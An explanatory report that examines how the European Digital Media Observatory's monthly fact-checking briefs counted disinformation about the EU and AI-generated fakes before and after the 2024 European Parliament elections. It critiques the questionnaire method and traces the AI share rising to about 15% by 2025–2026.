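# The EDMO briefs on disinformation and AI-generated content in the 2024 European Parliament elections

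## Who produced the briefs, and how were the figures made?

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) is an EU-funded network of fact-checkers, researchers and media-literacy specialists that studies online disinformation in Europe. In July 2021 it began publishing a monthly brief on the false stories that European fact-checkers had handled the previous month, with a percentage for each of several topics. Briefs no. 32 to 36 cover January to May 2024, the run-up to the European Parliament elections of 6 to 9 June. Over those months the share of fact-checking articles about the EU rose from 5% to 15%, while the share about content made or altered with AI stayed at about 4 to 5%. Both figures come from a questionnaire, so they depend on who answered it and what they counted.

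### EDMO and its fact-checkers

EDMO started work in June 2020 and entered a second mandate in January 2023. EDMO's *D.17 Public Report* (2024), which covers the second year of that mandate, describes a consortium coordinated by the European University Institute. Its partners include the universities of Amsterdam and Aarhus and the Italian fact-checking organisation Pagella Politica. EDMO also has 14 national and regional hubs, each a separate consortium. In May 2023, EDMO announced that the hubs now covered all 27 EU member states and Norway, six hubs having joined within the previous year.

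The percentages depend more on EDMO's fact-checking network than on the hubs. The network consists of independent organisations that report to EDMO on their work each month, and Pagella Politica and its sister site Facta coordinate it. It grew from 13 members in July 2021 to 37 by December 2022, according to EDMO's *From the pandemic to the war in Ukraine* (2023), a special edition that looked back on the first 18 briefs. By the 2024 elections it had more than 50 members, ranging from the international news agency AFP to small national outfits such as Re:Baltica in Latvia.

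EDMO's current *Admission Criteria* require an organisation to have published at least 15 fact-checking articles in the previous three months, disclose its ownership and any conflicts of interest, and be free of party control. Gori (2022), EDMO's secretary-general, already listed the 15-article minimum in a presentation that November. That minimum is little more than one article a week, so members can range from newsrooms that barely qualify to those that publish several a day. This difference matters when EDMO adds up their figures.

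The EU funds this work, and brief no. 36 carries the contract number, LC-01935415. This puts EDMO in a slightly awkward position, because it counts false stories about the EU. Under EDMO's guiding principles, no funder may sit on a decision-making body, and the European Commission may attend only as an observer. EDMO also discloses in its conflict-of-interest statements that Pagella Politica and Facta are partners in Meta's third-party fact-checking programme. Neither relationship is evidence that anyone distorted the counts. But one organisation coordinates the network, answers the questionnaire and edits the results, and EDMO's methodology notes in the briefs mention no outside check on the figures.

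### The briefs and the Task Force

EDMO ran two operations in the months before the vote, and it is easy to mix them up.

EDMO's fact-checking network produced the monthly briefs, the older of the two series. They covered whatever its members were checking and came out whether or not there was an election. The other series came from the Task Force, a group that EDMO set up to watch for disinformation before the 2024 European Parliament elections. Its 20 members were a chair, a secretary, one representative from each of the 14 hubs, three members of EDMO's Advisory Council and a media-literacy expert. They were volunteers, and EDMO described the group as fully independent of any public institution.

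Most of what the Task Force produced was news and analysis, and EDMO's *Final Report Task Force on the 2024 European Parliament Elections* lists it:

- The *Disinfo Bulletin*, a newsletter of three or four bullet points that went out every weekday morning from 8 April to 11 June 2024. It ran to nearly 50 issues and had more than 800 subscribers.
- *Weekly Insights and Early Warnings*, nine issues in the nine weeks before the vote, with analyses of 22 false narratives and 27 early warnings. The warnings rested on the idea that disinformation follows the news. When the US Senate approved a new military aid package for Ukraine, for instance, the editors expected more false stories about EU countries fighting there, and EDMO counts that among the forecasts that came true.
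- A study of the narratives in thirteen elections in twelve European countries in 2023, from more than 1,000 fact-checking articles. The first edition came out late that year and a revised one in March 2024.
- A preliminary assessment that rated twelve risks to the 2024 vote, AI-generated disinformation among them, and a separate article on AI.

The final report followed in July 2024.

EDMO has given two dates for the founding of the Task Force: January 2023 in the final report and May 2023 on its web page *European Elections*. The public report of December 2024 includes both. EDMO probably decided on the group when its second contract began in mid-January and introduced it to the public in the spring. It scheduled the official presentation for its annual conference in Brussels on 25 May 2023 and described the group as new in the press notice for that conference. None of these documents explains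 why the dates differ.

The two operations also shared editors. Tommaso Canetta, deputy director of Pagella Politica/Facta and coordinator of EDMO's fact-checking work, and Enzo Panizio, a journalist there, edited the monthly briefs and were also responsible for the Task Force's main publications. The chair of the Task Force, Giovanni Zagni, also came from Pagella Politica/Facta. The Task Force reused the network's numbers. Its final report opens with the rise from 5% to 15% and reprints the chart from the briefs, so a reader could easily mistake the 15% for the Task Force's own measurement. EDMO does distinguish the two in a footnote that explains the briefs and their survey, and in a later chapter that lists them among the network's regular activities.

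### From questionnaire to percentage

EDMO gets the figures in the briefs by sending its members a questionnaire. *Monthly Situational Reports & Best-of Map*, the current web page for the series, confirms that the questionnaire goes to the whole network. EDMO does not take the figures from its searchable archive of members' fact-checks, which had more than 13,000 entries by October 2024.

Not every organisation in the network replies. An average of 11 replied for the first three briefs in 2021, and 27 for the last three of 2022. For May 2024, 34 replied, out of more than 50 in the network. The contributors also change. The German news agency dpa and the broadcaster Deutsche Welle were among the 28 contributors for May 2023 but are not on the list for May 2024. EDMO uses the replies it receives and describes no correction for the missing organisations.

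Respondents report how many fact-checking articles they published in the month and how many dealt with each topic on EDMO's list. They seem to sort the articles by topic themselves, since EDMO describes a survey that gathers numbers and materials and does not mention recoding the articles centrally. The editors then pool the responses and divide the number of articles on each topic by the total number of articles. EDMO calls this total "total detected disinformation", but it counts the articles that the responding fact-checkers published, not the false content in circulation.

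Brief no. 36 shows the arithmetic. It appeared on 6 June 2024, the day voting began, under the title EDMO's *EU-related disinformation keeps growing before the EU Parliament elections* (2024). The 34 organisations had published 1,643 fact-checking articles in May, and 250 of them were about the EU:

250 ÷ 1,643 = 0.152, or 15%.

EDMO did the same for six other topics. In the table, the third column gives the exact result of the division and the fourth gives the figure EDMO printed.

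| Topic, May 2024 | Articles | Share of 1,643 | As printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 250 | 15.2% | 15% |
| Israel–Hamas conflict | 152 | 9.3% | 9% |
| War in Ukraine | 121 | 7.4% | 8% |
| Climate change | 104 | 6.3% | 6% |
| COVID-19 | 104 | 6.3% | 6% |
| Immigration | 97 | 5.9% | 6% |
| LGBTQ+ and gender issues | 36 | 2.2% | 2% |

The Ukraine figure looks like a harmless rounding error, but it is a reason not to conclude much from a change of one percentage point.

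EDMO calculates percentages from all members' articles combined, so a member with 200 articles in a month counts ten times as much as a member with 20. The combined figure can hide large differences between members. In the first brief, *Disinformation in June exploits soccer and vacations to hit COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), 12 organisations reported 1,279 articles, of which 490 (38.3%) were about COVID-19, but the share was 12% at Mimikama in Austria and 27% at Maldita in Spain. That brief included these differences, but brief no. 36 gives only combined figures, so an outsider cannot tell whether the 15% reflects a rise across the continent or a busy month at a few large newsrooms.

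EDMO added topics to its counts in response to events. It counted disinformation about COVID-19 from the first brief, about the war in Ukraine from February 2022 and about climate change from July 2022. Until the end of 2022, it described false stories about migrants, LGBTQ+ people and the EU but did not count them.

EDMO next began tracking AI-generated disinformation, in March 2023. *EDMO Starts Monitoring Disinformation Generated by AI*, a notice from the CEDMO hub, gives the first result, which was 47 of 1,006 articles from 23 organisations, or 5%. EDMO classes AI as a technique for making false stories, not a topic, and reports its share separately. An article about a fabricated picture of an EU politician could presumably count towards both the AI share and a topic's share.

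EDMO began monitoring the EU as a topic in its brief for May 2023, no. 24, *Disinformation related to climate change is growing in May* (2023). It planned to follow the topic for the year up to the elections, starting early so that it could compare the campaign with the months before it. The first count included 53 articles concerning the EU, its institutions, its laws or its representatives, and EDMO added that they portrayed these as immoral or antidemocratic. It is unclear whether articles had to do so to be counted or whether EDMO was just describing what it had found. The Task Force's final report describes the topic more broadly, as false stories that involved the EU.

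### Narratives and the most widespread stories

Most of each brief is the editors' summary of what the false stories were about. The unit of this summary is the "disinformation narrative", which EDMO defines in a statement on the network's methodology as "a clear message that emerges from a consistent set of contents", where fact-checking can show those contents to be false.

In one example there, fact-checkers might find doctored images of President Zelensky wearing swastikas, photographs of West European neo-Nazis captioned as Ukrainians, and scenes from films about the Third Reich captioned as marches in Kyiv. EDMO would then report a narrative that Ukrainians are Nazis. By this it means only that many separate falsehoods convey the same message, and it does not estimate how common far-right views are in Ukraine.

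In the other, harder example, EDMO grants that it is legitimate to think that too many migrants from Muslim-majority countries live in Europe and that their values do not fit European ones. But if fact-checkers keep finding invented arrival figures and old videos with misleading captions that all point to this opinion, EDMO will report it as a disinformation narrative, because the false material is meant to convey it. EDMO wants people to treat the opinion separately from its use as a disinformation narrative, which is hard to do when reading a one-line summary in a brief.

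The statement is much less useful for understanding the counts. EDMO does not explain how a member should decide what an article is about, whether an article that fits two topics counts twice, or how fact-checkers establish that something was made by AI. EDMO mentions AI only once in the statement, when it lists AI-generated images among the kinds of false content that could feed the migration narrative.

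Some false stories fit more than one topic. In May 2024, some accused Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, of a conflict of interest during the pandemic, which fits both the EU and COVID-19. Others exaggerated the EU's new Migration and Asylum Pact, which fits both the EU and immigration. The seven topics in the table add up to 864 articles. If no article counts twice, 779 articles, or 47% of the total, fell outside all seven, and with double counting the number is higher. Double counting doesn't affect the EU share, which is 250 articles out of 1,643. That share would be less reliable if members followed different rules, with one filing the migration pact under the EU and another under immigration.

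Each brief also has a short list of the false stories with the widest circulation in the EU, "based on the fact-checkers' reports". For May 2024 EDMO named four:

- The wife of the man who shot the Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, was a Ukrainian refugee.
- The West or NATO was entering the war in Ukraine directly, a claim that came with various images and videos.
- A White House spokesperson had explained why the US supports Nazism in Ukraine.
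- The UN had halved its estimate of the women and children killed in Gaza.

Circulation here seems to mean spread across borders, not views or shares. EDMO ranked the ten biggest stories of its first 18 briefs by the number of countries in which members had detected them, with 22 for the claim that Ukraine hosts secret American bio-labs. None of the four stories from May 2024 was about the EU as such, although the EU had the largest share of articles that month. A topic can account for many articles even if its stories each stay within one country, as the German rumours about invalid ballot papers did.

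### Monthly Reports since July 2026

After 60 briefs, EDMO replaced them with Monthly Reports, the first of which is *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), published on 23 July. The questionnaire now goes to more than 70 organisations, and the reports also cover countries outside the EU, from the Balkans to Turkey and Georgia. The admission rules have also widened. When Gori presented the criteria in 2022, members had to focus on the European Union. They now must focus on Europe in a wide sense, meaning the countries of the Council of Europe plus Kosovo, Belarus and Russia.

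GLOBSEC, a Bratislava think tank, writes a new section on foreign information manipulation. Canetta still edits the rest, now with Lucia Bertoldini. The EU still pays for the briefs, under a new contract.

Despite the new name, the percentages cover the same territory as in 2024. Of the 46 organisations that answered for June 2026, EDMO counted articles only from the 32 in the EU and Norway. Those 32 published 1,361 articles, which happens to be the total that 28 organisations reported for May 2023.

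## How much disinformation about the EU did the briefs record, and what does the count measure?

EDMO's fact-checkers reported almost five times as many articles about the EU in May 2024 as in May 2023, while their total output grew by only about a fifth. The May 2023 figure comes from CEDMO's *New EDMO Fact-checking Brief is Out!* (2023), and the rest come from the monthly briefs.

| Month | Organisations replying | All articles | Articles about the EU | EU-related share |
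|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 28 | 1,361 | 53 | 4% |
| January 2024 | 34 | 1,490 | 81 | 5% |
| February 2024 | 35 | 1,488 | 113 | 8% |
| March 2024 | 36 | 1,729 | 135 | 8% |
| April 2024 | 36 | 1,716 | 188 | 11% |
| May 2024 | 34 | 1,643 | 250 | 15% |

The rise from 5% to 15% that the Task Force quoted starts from a low point. EDMO's *As the farmers' protests gain traction in the public debate in January* (2024) reports that the share "dropped by 3%" in January, presumably meaning three percentage points, which would put December at about 8%. On that estimate, the share was no higher in March than in December and then nearly doubled in April and May, so the rise in those two months most needs explaining.

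The share of articles about EU-related disinformation began to fall in June, the month of the vote. It was 12% (209 of 1,750 articles), according to EDMO's *Post-election disinformation suggests election rigging in June* (2024), though the EU was still the largest of the regular topics. By September the share was back to 4% (71 of 1,817) (EDMO, *Disinformation in the EU looks at the US presidential race in September*, 2024).

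The percentage has since stayed within a narrow range. EDMO's *Disinformation in January suggests that the EU overturns national elections* (2025) gives 6% for January 2025, and its *Extremist forces keep flooding Europe with disinformation* (2025) gives 7% for September 2025. The May figures, which avoid any seasonal effect, were clearly highest in the election year. They were 4% in 2023, 15% in 2024, 8% in 2025 and, in EDMO's *Hantavirus disinformation rekindles COVID and vaccines conspiracy theories* (2026), 5% in 2026. EDMO reported 5% again for June 2026.

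### The false stories behind the figures

In its final report, the Task Force identified four main narratives from the campaign: that EU countries were joining the war in Ukraine, that climate change or the EU's response to it was a fraud, that the vote was rigged, and that migrants were "seizing power". EDMO considered most of them old stories adapted to the news, and different ones were prominent in different months.

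Farmers were the main subject of disinformation about the EU during the winter. As tractor protests spread from France and Germany, fact-checkers found old footage passed off as new and a claim that an EU directive would ban car repairs. EDMO's *Disinformation about farmers' protests keeps growing in February, fueling anti-EU sentiment* (2024) also records claims from that month that the EU was forcing people to eat insects and had approved the sale of lab-grown meat. Many such stories presented the Green Deal, the EU's package of climate policies, as a plan to ruin national farming.

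At the end of February, President Macron of France spoke openly about possibly sending European troops to Ukraine. EDMO's *Macron's words and Crocus' terrorist attack boost disinformation about Ukraine* (2024) describes the disinformation that followed in March, including a website, supposedly from the French armed forces ministry, that called on 200,000 people to sign up for Ukraine. A false story in Spain and Portugal claimed that Portugal was calling up reservists and imposing €500 fines on those who refused. By April, the stories claimed that French troops were arriving in Ukraine and that officers from EU countries were dying there.

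In May, false stories about the EU mostly portrayed it as corrupt or hostile to national interests. One false claim was that Ursula von der Leyen had been arrested in the European Parliament, and another was that the European Central Bank planned to ban cash to monitor people's spending.

False claims about the voting also spread. Germans read that ballot papers with a hole or a clipped corner were invalid, when these marks let blind people vote with a template. Italians read that a low turnout would trigger a referendum on leaving the EU. After the vote, EDMO listed claims of a rigged election among the five most widespread false stories of June.

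The stories about migrants show that the Task Force's four narratives are not a breakdown of the EU-related articles. In Catalonia, a political party put up campaign signs reading "Welcome to the Islamic Emirate of Catalonia", and social media users then shared photographs of them, claiming that migrants were responsible. The story was about a Spanish regional election, and a fact-checker would more naturally have filed it under immigration than under the EU.

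### What the count measures

The EU-related share covers much more than the election. It includes false stories about the digital euro as well as those about ballot papers, and EDMO gives no separate figure for claims about the vote.

The overlap between topics matters most for April, when some of the rise in the EU count may have come from fact-checkers filing under the EU what they had filed under Ukraine. In March, EDMO treated the stories about troops as part of the Ukraine topic, whose share reached 14% while the EU's stayed at 8%. *EU-related disinformation peaks in April* (2024) attributes the increase in the EU share to the same narrative and describes the two topics as overlapping. From March to April, the number of articles on Ukraine fell from 240 to 167, while the number on the EU rose from 135 to 188.

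Another problem is that EDMO counts articles rather than claims, so a false claim checked by ten outlets counts ten times. In February 2024 a false story that French farmers had thrown manure at the Ukrainian embassy in Paris circulated in at least eight countries. EDMO links to eight articles about it, four of them by AFP in different languages, but does not explain whether AFP would report those four as separate articles or as one. Repeated checks are still informative, since a story that many newsrooms find worth checking has probably spread widely. But an increase in articles could come from more false claims or from the same number of claims spreading to more countries.

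The most serious difficulty is that fact-checkers choose what to check. Suppose that 1,000 new false claims circulate every month, 200 of them about the EU, and that fact-checkers have time to write 100 articles a month. In January they write five about the EU, so the EU share is 5%. By May the election is near and readers are asking about it, so they write ten. The EU share doubles to 10%, although the number of false claims about the EU hasn't changed.

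Fact-checkers had good reason to shift their attention in this way in 2024. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, whose membership largely overlaps with that of EDMO's network, had set up a shared database, Elections24Check, for the election campaign. A Russian campaign known as Operation Matrioska also tried to distract fact-checkers from real disinformation, using numerous social media accounts and fake emails to press them to look into planted material.

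The counts allow a rough check of the invented example, in which every extra article about the EU replaces one about something else. The network published 1,409 articles on other subjects in January 2024 and nearly as many in May (1,393), so the 169 extra EU articles came on top of its usual work. This is weak evidence against a one-for-one swap. But between April and May, articles on other subjects fell by 135 while EU articles rose by 62, and newsrooms may well add staff before an election, so the totals can't settle whether EU articles displaced others.

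Research on how individual newsrooms choose what to check would help more. Morejón-Llamas and Micaletto-Belda (2026) study the editorial behaviour of the five Spanish fact-checking organisations in Elections24Check. To separate fact-checkers' attention from the circulation of disinformation in EDMO's figures, researchers would need a similar study of EDMO's 30 or so respondents and an independent measure of what was circulating.

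The list of respondents also changed between April and May, which adds uncertainty. Seven organisations named for April, including dpa and Deutsche Welle, are missing from the May list, and four new ones appear. EDMO gives 34 respondents for May but names only 33, so one of the seven may have replied after all. The increase in EU articles must have come from organisations that replied in both months or from the new ones, since losing respondents could not have raised the number.

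The ranking of topics also depends on which months are counted and on whether "the EU" is a category at all. EDMO described the EU as the most targeted of its regular topics in May. But of the 8,066 articles the briefs record from January to May, 778 were about Ukraine, 767 about the EU and 644 about climate change. *Food and farming weaponized during EU elections*, a bulletin from the coalition Climate Action Against Disinformation, reports that Ukraine also comes first in the Elections24Check database, with climate change second.

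EDMO did not measure how many people saw the false stories, believed them or changed their vote because of them. A claim with 300 views counts as much as one with three million if each gets one fact-checking article. The 15% figure therefore does not show whether or how disinformation affected the election.

### Why the count is still useful

Recognising a false claim about an election often takes local knowledge. The 2024 vote consisted of 27 national campaigns, each with its own voting procedures, and EDMO argues that only local practitioners can supply the context accurately. In the case of the German ballot papers, someone has to read German, notice the rumour, and know or find out why the corner is missing. A central team in Brussels, or a keyword search, would probably miss many such claims.

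Repeating the questionnaire every month also gives a baseline. If EDMO had begun counting in April 2024, nobody could tell whether 11% was unusual. EDMO publishes the number of articles along with the percentages, so readers can redo the arithmetic, add up several months, or notice the dip in January. Many monitoring projects would be easier to assess if they did the same.

The timing and content of the stories make it likely that part of the rise was a real increase in false claims about the EU. The troop stories multiplied after Macron's remarks, and an approaching election would be expected to prompt rumours about invalid ballot papers. But the briefs don't show how large that increase was. They support the statement that fact-checkers published roughly three times as many articles on false claims about the EU in May as in January, but not that disinformation about the EU tripled. EDMO's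 own headline, that EU-related disinformation "keeps growing", goes further than its definition of the figure allows.

### EDMO's verdict on the vote

After the vote, Tommaso Canetta, who coordinates EDMO's fact-checking, wrote in an op-ed that the Task Force had detected "no major last-minute disinformation-related incidents". The Task Force reprinted the op-ed in its final report. Canetta was referring to the last days and hours of the campaign, when a convincing fake could spread before anyone had time to refute it. Over the campaign as a whole, EDMO had tracked several Russian operations, including Doppelgänger, which imitates the websites of Western media, and a network of copycat news sites called Pravda.

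Canetta suggested that the readiness of institutions, platforms and fact-checkers could have deterred malicious actors from a major attempt. This is possible, but the absence of a major incident is weak evidence for it, because there would also have been none if nobody had planned one. The Rapid Response System, the emergency channel to the platforms, handled 18 notifications before the vote, of which seven went to Meta, six to YouTube and five to TikTok. In 12 cases the platform removed or banned at least some of the content or accounts, and in three it found no breach of its rules. EDMO judged that the system had performed well but acknowledged that no major incident had tested it at the end.

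Canetta argued more broadly that last-minute incidents are the smaller danger. He called the election a battle won in an "attrition war" that Europe could still lose, and asked how many citizens would have avoided forming opinions on false premises if the fight against disinformation had received for five years the attention it got for a few months. The final report similarly says, in its discussion of the Rapid Response System, that disinformation usually works through an "endless hammering of the same narratives" by items that hardly matter individually. EDMO's *Ukraine, Gaza and elections* (2025), which Canetta co-edited, made the same case a year later, comparing disinformation to drops of water wearing away a rock.

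Canetta's argument is plausible, and it explains why EDMO didn't treat a calm election week as the end of the problem. The briefs offer only limited support for it. They show the same narratives returning month after month, but the harm it describes is in what people gradually come to believe, which EDMO did not survey. The count may also understate repetition, because when a refuted claim returns, a fact-checker can share the old article instead of writing a new one.

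## How much of the disinformation used AI, and did the share grow?

From January to May 2024, EDMO's members reported 8,066 fact-checking articles, of which 355 (4.4%) were about content made or altered with AI. The share did not grow as the election approached, but it rose afterwards, to about 16% in December 2025.

The table covers EDMO's first two months of monitoring AI, the five months before the election, and two later months. The March 2023 count comes from CEDMO and the others from EDMO's briefs and first Monthly Report. The percentages are recalculated from the counts because EDMO rounds its percentages to whole numbers.

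| Month | All articles | Articles about AI content | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1,006 | 47 | 4.7% |
| April 2023 | 1,402 | 57 | 4.1% |
| January 2024 | 1,490 | 59 | 4.0% |
| February 2024 | 1,488 | 73 | 4.9% |
| March 2024 | 1,729 | 87 | 5.0% |
| April 2024 | 1,716 | 77 | 4.5% |
| May 2024 | 1,643 | 59 | 3.6% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 15.7% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15.4% |

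### The share before the election

EDMO began the series by writing in *Monthly fact-checking brief no. 22 is out* that March 2023 "marks the dawn of A.I. generated mass disinformation". A month later, in *Is the COVID-19 infodemic fading away?* (2023), it called the share of disinformation that used AI "low and stable", and it used the same words for January 2024.

EDMO put the AI share at 5% for February, March and April 2024 and 4% for May. Based on the article counts, the share peaked in March and had fallen by more than a quarter by May. April's 77 articles out of 1,716 come to 4.49%, which rounds to 4%, but EDMO printed 5% and described the share as stable.

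The decline of 28 articles is too small to mean much, because EDMO counts articles and a couple of widely checked images could account for it. But over the same two months the number of articles about the EU rose from 135 to 250, so AI fakes did not drive that rise.

The 4% is a share of all articles, including those about vaccines and Gaza, so it is not the share of election disinformation that used AI. EDMO does not report how many of the articles about the EU involved AI. For May, the share of the 250 EU articles that did could be anywhere from 0%, if none of the 59 AI articles were about the EU, to 24%, if all of them were.

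EDMO's examples suggest that the true figure was nearer the bottom of that range. In January they included pictures of protesting farmers, the American politician Nikki Haley behind bars, and the Eiffel Tower on fire. The March examples included images of a burning Louvre pyramid, which social media users blamed on immigrants, and a pregnant male doll supposedly on sale. In April, some images exaggerated anti-immigration protests in Ireland and others attacked Greek politicians. The farmers' protests were connected to EU policy, but none of the examples that EDMO labelled as AI in these five briefs was about the European Parliament vote.

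EDMO gave no examples of AI content for May. It reported the false story that Ursula von der Leyen had been arrested in the European Parliament, and linked to a Portuguese fact-check of an image of the supposed arrest. EDMO did not say how the image was made, so it is unclear whether it is one of the 59.

### How widely the AI fakes spread

A technique can be rare and still produce some of the most widespread stories. In February 2024, three of the four false stories that EDMO listed as having the widest circulation in the EU were AI fakes:

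- Images showed tractors and bales of straw in front of the Eiffel Tower.
- In an audio recording, the mother of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who had just died, seemed to blame his widow for his death.
- In a video, a presenter on the news channel France 24 seemed to announce that President Macron had cancelled a trip to Kyiv because of a Ukrainian plot to kill him.

The fourth was a clip from a video game, passed off as Houthi rockets fired at American warships.

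One of the top four in March was also an AI fake. After gunmen attacked Crocus City Hall, a concert hall near Moscow, a deepfake showed Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, praising the killings. The Russian television channel NTV aired it within hours, giving it much of its initial audience, and it then spread on social media.

EDMO did not label any of the top four stories in January, April or May as AI-made. One April story is doubtful, the claim that President Zelensky had bought Highgrove House from the British royal family. EDMO listed it without mentioning AI, but linked to a Romanian fact-check that describes the news item as fabricated with AI.

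AI fakes made up four of the 20 most widespread stories (20%), against 4.4% of the articles. The difference is mostly due to February, which had three of the four. In the other four months, AI fakes made up one of the 16 top stories (6%), which is not far from their share of articles. There is also some evidence from 2023 that AI fakes spread more widely than other disinformation. CEDMO noted that the few AI fakes of March 2023 had circulated widely, and a fabricated image of Julian Assange in prison was among the top four stories that April.

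EDMO seems to rank stories by the number of countries they reached, which also favours pictures, because an image of tractors at the Eiffel Tower can spread without translation.

### The late fake that EDMO feared

The Task Force worried less about large numbers of AI fakes than about a single convincing one, released too late for anyone to refute it before the vote. Its precedent was Slovakia, where an audio recording circulated shortly before the parliamentary election of September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, appeared to discuss buying votes from the Roma minority. ABC News' *European Union braces for foreign disinformation as voters head to polls* describes such recordings as AI-generated impersonations. Šimečka's party lost, but the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, cautions that nobody can prove disinformation was the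 main cause.

The Task Force's article *Prebunking AI-generated disinformation ahead of EU elections* also focused on audio. ("Prebunking" means warning people about a false story or technique before they encounter it.) According to EDMO's summary in the final report, the article argued that ordinary listeners find fake audio hard to detect and that it can spread faster than fact-checkers can respond. It cited the Slovak recording and fake automated phone calls to voters in New Hampshire. It considered other AI techniques less worrying for the moment because, although they could produce false content quickly and cheaply, they did not yet seem able to make it hyperrealistic.

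In its preliminary risk assessment, the Task Force rated AI-generated disinformation a "medium-high" risk, the same as unfair conduct by politicians. It rated three of the twelve risks higher: familiar false narratives about the elections, cyber threats, and coordinated operations to amplify disinformation. This ranking seems sensible given what the briefs recorded, although a risk rating is difficult to test against one election because a medium-high risk can easily fail to materialise.

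Fact-checkers were also worried about audio. At EDMO's fact-checking conference in Brussels in May 2024, they named an AI fake released late in the campaign as one of the scenarios that concerned them most. EDMO responded by recruiting volunteers for a pool of AI experts, on call from 3 to 10 June. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network helped to expand the pool and draw up forms for notifications and feedback. The pool was meant to let several experts from different countries examine a suspicious recording and perhaps agree on a verdict, so that a newsroom would not have to rely on one or two people whom those behind the fake might try to discredit or harass.

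On 6 June, as voting began, EDMO (2024) warned again in the last issue of the Task Force's *Weekly Insights* that AI-generated pictures, videos, audio or text might appear a few hours before the vote, as had happened in Poland and Slovakia in autumn 2023 and in Croatia in April 2024. In the end, nobody needed the pool, and the Task Force found no major incident in the last days.

The monthly count for May could not have settled this, because Brief no. 36 stops at 31 May and the Task Force was worried about the days after that. Even a successful fake like the one in Slovakia might have added only a few dozen articles to the June total. The evidence for the final week is the Task Force's own monitoring.

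EDMO took the 4% as confirmation of its forecast that AI content would not circulate "massively" before the vote, and attributed this to "the current limitations of the available technology". The forecast about volume was right, but the explanation is harder to check. AI may not have been good enough in 2024, or few people may have needed it, since they could already mislead with old footage, which is free and looks real because it is real. They used old footage to exaggerate the farmers' protests, and in April they put new captions on old videos to inflate the crisis between Israel and Iran.

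### Growth since 2025

The share of disinformation that used AI rose as the tools improved, which fits the explanation that the technology was the obstacle better than it fits the other explanation.

EDMO's *Israel-Iran war* (2025), which covers June 2025, was the first brief in this period to lead its headline with AI. According to EDMO, this was the first time AI-generated content had led "the charge of false news". EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025) then reported a new record. The November brief also led with AI, and in December 252 of 1,605 articles dealt with AI-generated disinformation, which EDMO (2026) described as another record.

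By then AI accounted for more articles than any topic EDMO tracked. In December 2025 there were 150 articles about immigration, 146 about Ukraine and 107 about the EU, according to EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026). In May 2024, AI had accounted for fewer articles than every regular topic except LGBTQ+ and gender issues. Many of the 252 AI articles probably also count towards a topic. The EU was among the subjects this time, and the December brief's headline describes AI fakes portraying it as a "collapsing autocracy".

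The share then dropped in May 2026. EDMO reported that it rose four percentage points in June, to about 15% (210 of 1,361 articles), which implies about 11% for May. It attributed the increase mainly to the football World Cup, when AI-generated videos of female fans, many of them sexualised, became a viral trend. One popular fake showed a supporter dressed as Adolf Hitler at a Germany match, and others showed commentators making racist remarks that they had never made.

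June's figure therefore includes a good deal of material that has little to do with politics. Four percentage points of June's total is about 54 articles, and a single trend covered by dozens of newsrooms could account for most of them. But AI also appeared in more familiar kinds of disinformation that month. Fact-checkers found AI-generated content showing a Danish school class at Muslim prayer, a street that migrants had supposedly wrecked after a Paris Saint-Germain victory, and Zelensky imitating a pose of Hitler's.

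AI-generated content also still ranks among the most widespread stories. For September 2026, EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) lists AI-generated content about floods in Nepal and Tibet among the top five, along with "misleading or AI generated" material that appeared to show Ukrainians being taken to the front by force. But AI now makes the headlines less often. The last five briefs, for January to May 2026, all led on other subjects, as BECID's *Monthly fact-checking brief no. 60 is out* shows. The most recent report, announced on 19 November in EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 5 is out* (2026), focuses on false claims about protests in France. AI may get less prominence because a share of around 15% is no longer newsworthy.

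EDMO has offered several reasons for the growth. In its lessons from the 2024 and 2025 elections, it notes that synthetic video, cloned voices and machine-written articles are now easy to obtain. It found that people made the World Cup videos partly to earn money from them, and it has argued more generally that platforms' payment schemes reward influencers for posting ever more polarising content. Organised campaigns have also adopted the tools. In the headline of its November 2025 brief, EDMO described pro-Russian and xenophobic disinformation as relying "more and more" on generative AI.

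These reasons are compatible. Better tools make fakes easier to produce, which encourages both propagandists and people chasing advertising revenue. But we can't separate the reasons using the counts, because EDMO does not report who made the AI content or why. The distinction matters when choosing a response, since ending payments for viral fakes would discourage the person making football videos much more than it would a state-backed campaign.

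### Are the figures comparable?

EDMO's 2024 briefs counted false stories "using AI-generated content", while its more recent ones count disinformation "created or manipulated" with AI. Some of the growth could come from this change in wording, because the newer phrase more clearly includes real footage that someone has altered. The effect was probably small, since EDMO already included altered videos of the Eiffel Tower among its AI examples in January 2024, and the Danilov deepfake that March.

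The number of respondents does not explain the growth either, since it was 34 in May 2024, 38 in December 2025 and 32 in June 2026 (counting only the EU and Norway). A smaller total does not explain it, because the 210 AI articles of June 2026 would still have been 13% of the larger total for May 2024. Newsrooms' choices of what to check could matter more, as they could for the EU count.

A more serious problem is that AI content is often hard to identify, as EDMO acknowledges, and EDMO has not published a rule for uncertain cases. In February 2024, for example, it described a recording of the chef Gordon Ramsay praising anti-migrant protesters in Ireland as "likely" AI-generated. Members might differ on whether to count such a recording. The figures could also rise over time as fact-checkers gain experience and better tools, or fall as fakes become more convincing.

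If the AI share in May 2024 had been as high as in June 2026, about 250 of that month's articles would have been about AI content. Fact-checkers counted 59, so for poor detection to explain the whole increase, they would have had to miss more than three-quarters of the AI content in material they were already examining. This is hard to believe for images and video, given the quality of most fakes at the time. Most of the increase in articles about visible or audible AI fakes is therefore probably real.

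Fact-checkers have a reason to establish whether AI was used in images, audio and video that they usually lack with text. Showing that AI made a picture is often enough to refute it. To refute an article claiming that the European Central Bank will ban cash, a fact-checker has to show that the bank has no such plan, whether a person or a chatbot wrote the article. Nearly all of EDMO's examples are images, audio or video.

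AI-written propaganda existed before the election. At the end of May 2024, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that covert influence campaigns linked to Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its tools, though according to the Task Force's final report, the campaigns apparently gained little from them. In May 2024, a fact-checker could have reviewed an article that one of these campaigns wrote with a chatbot, and it could have ended up among the 1,584 that EDMO did not count as AI.

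## How were the findings cited, and do other studies agree?

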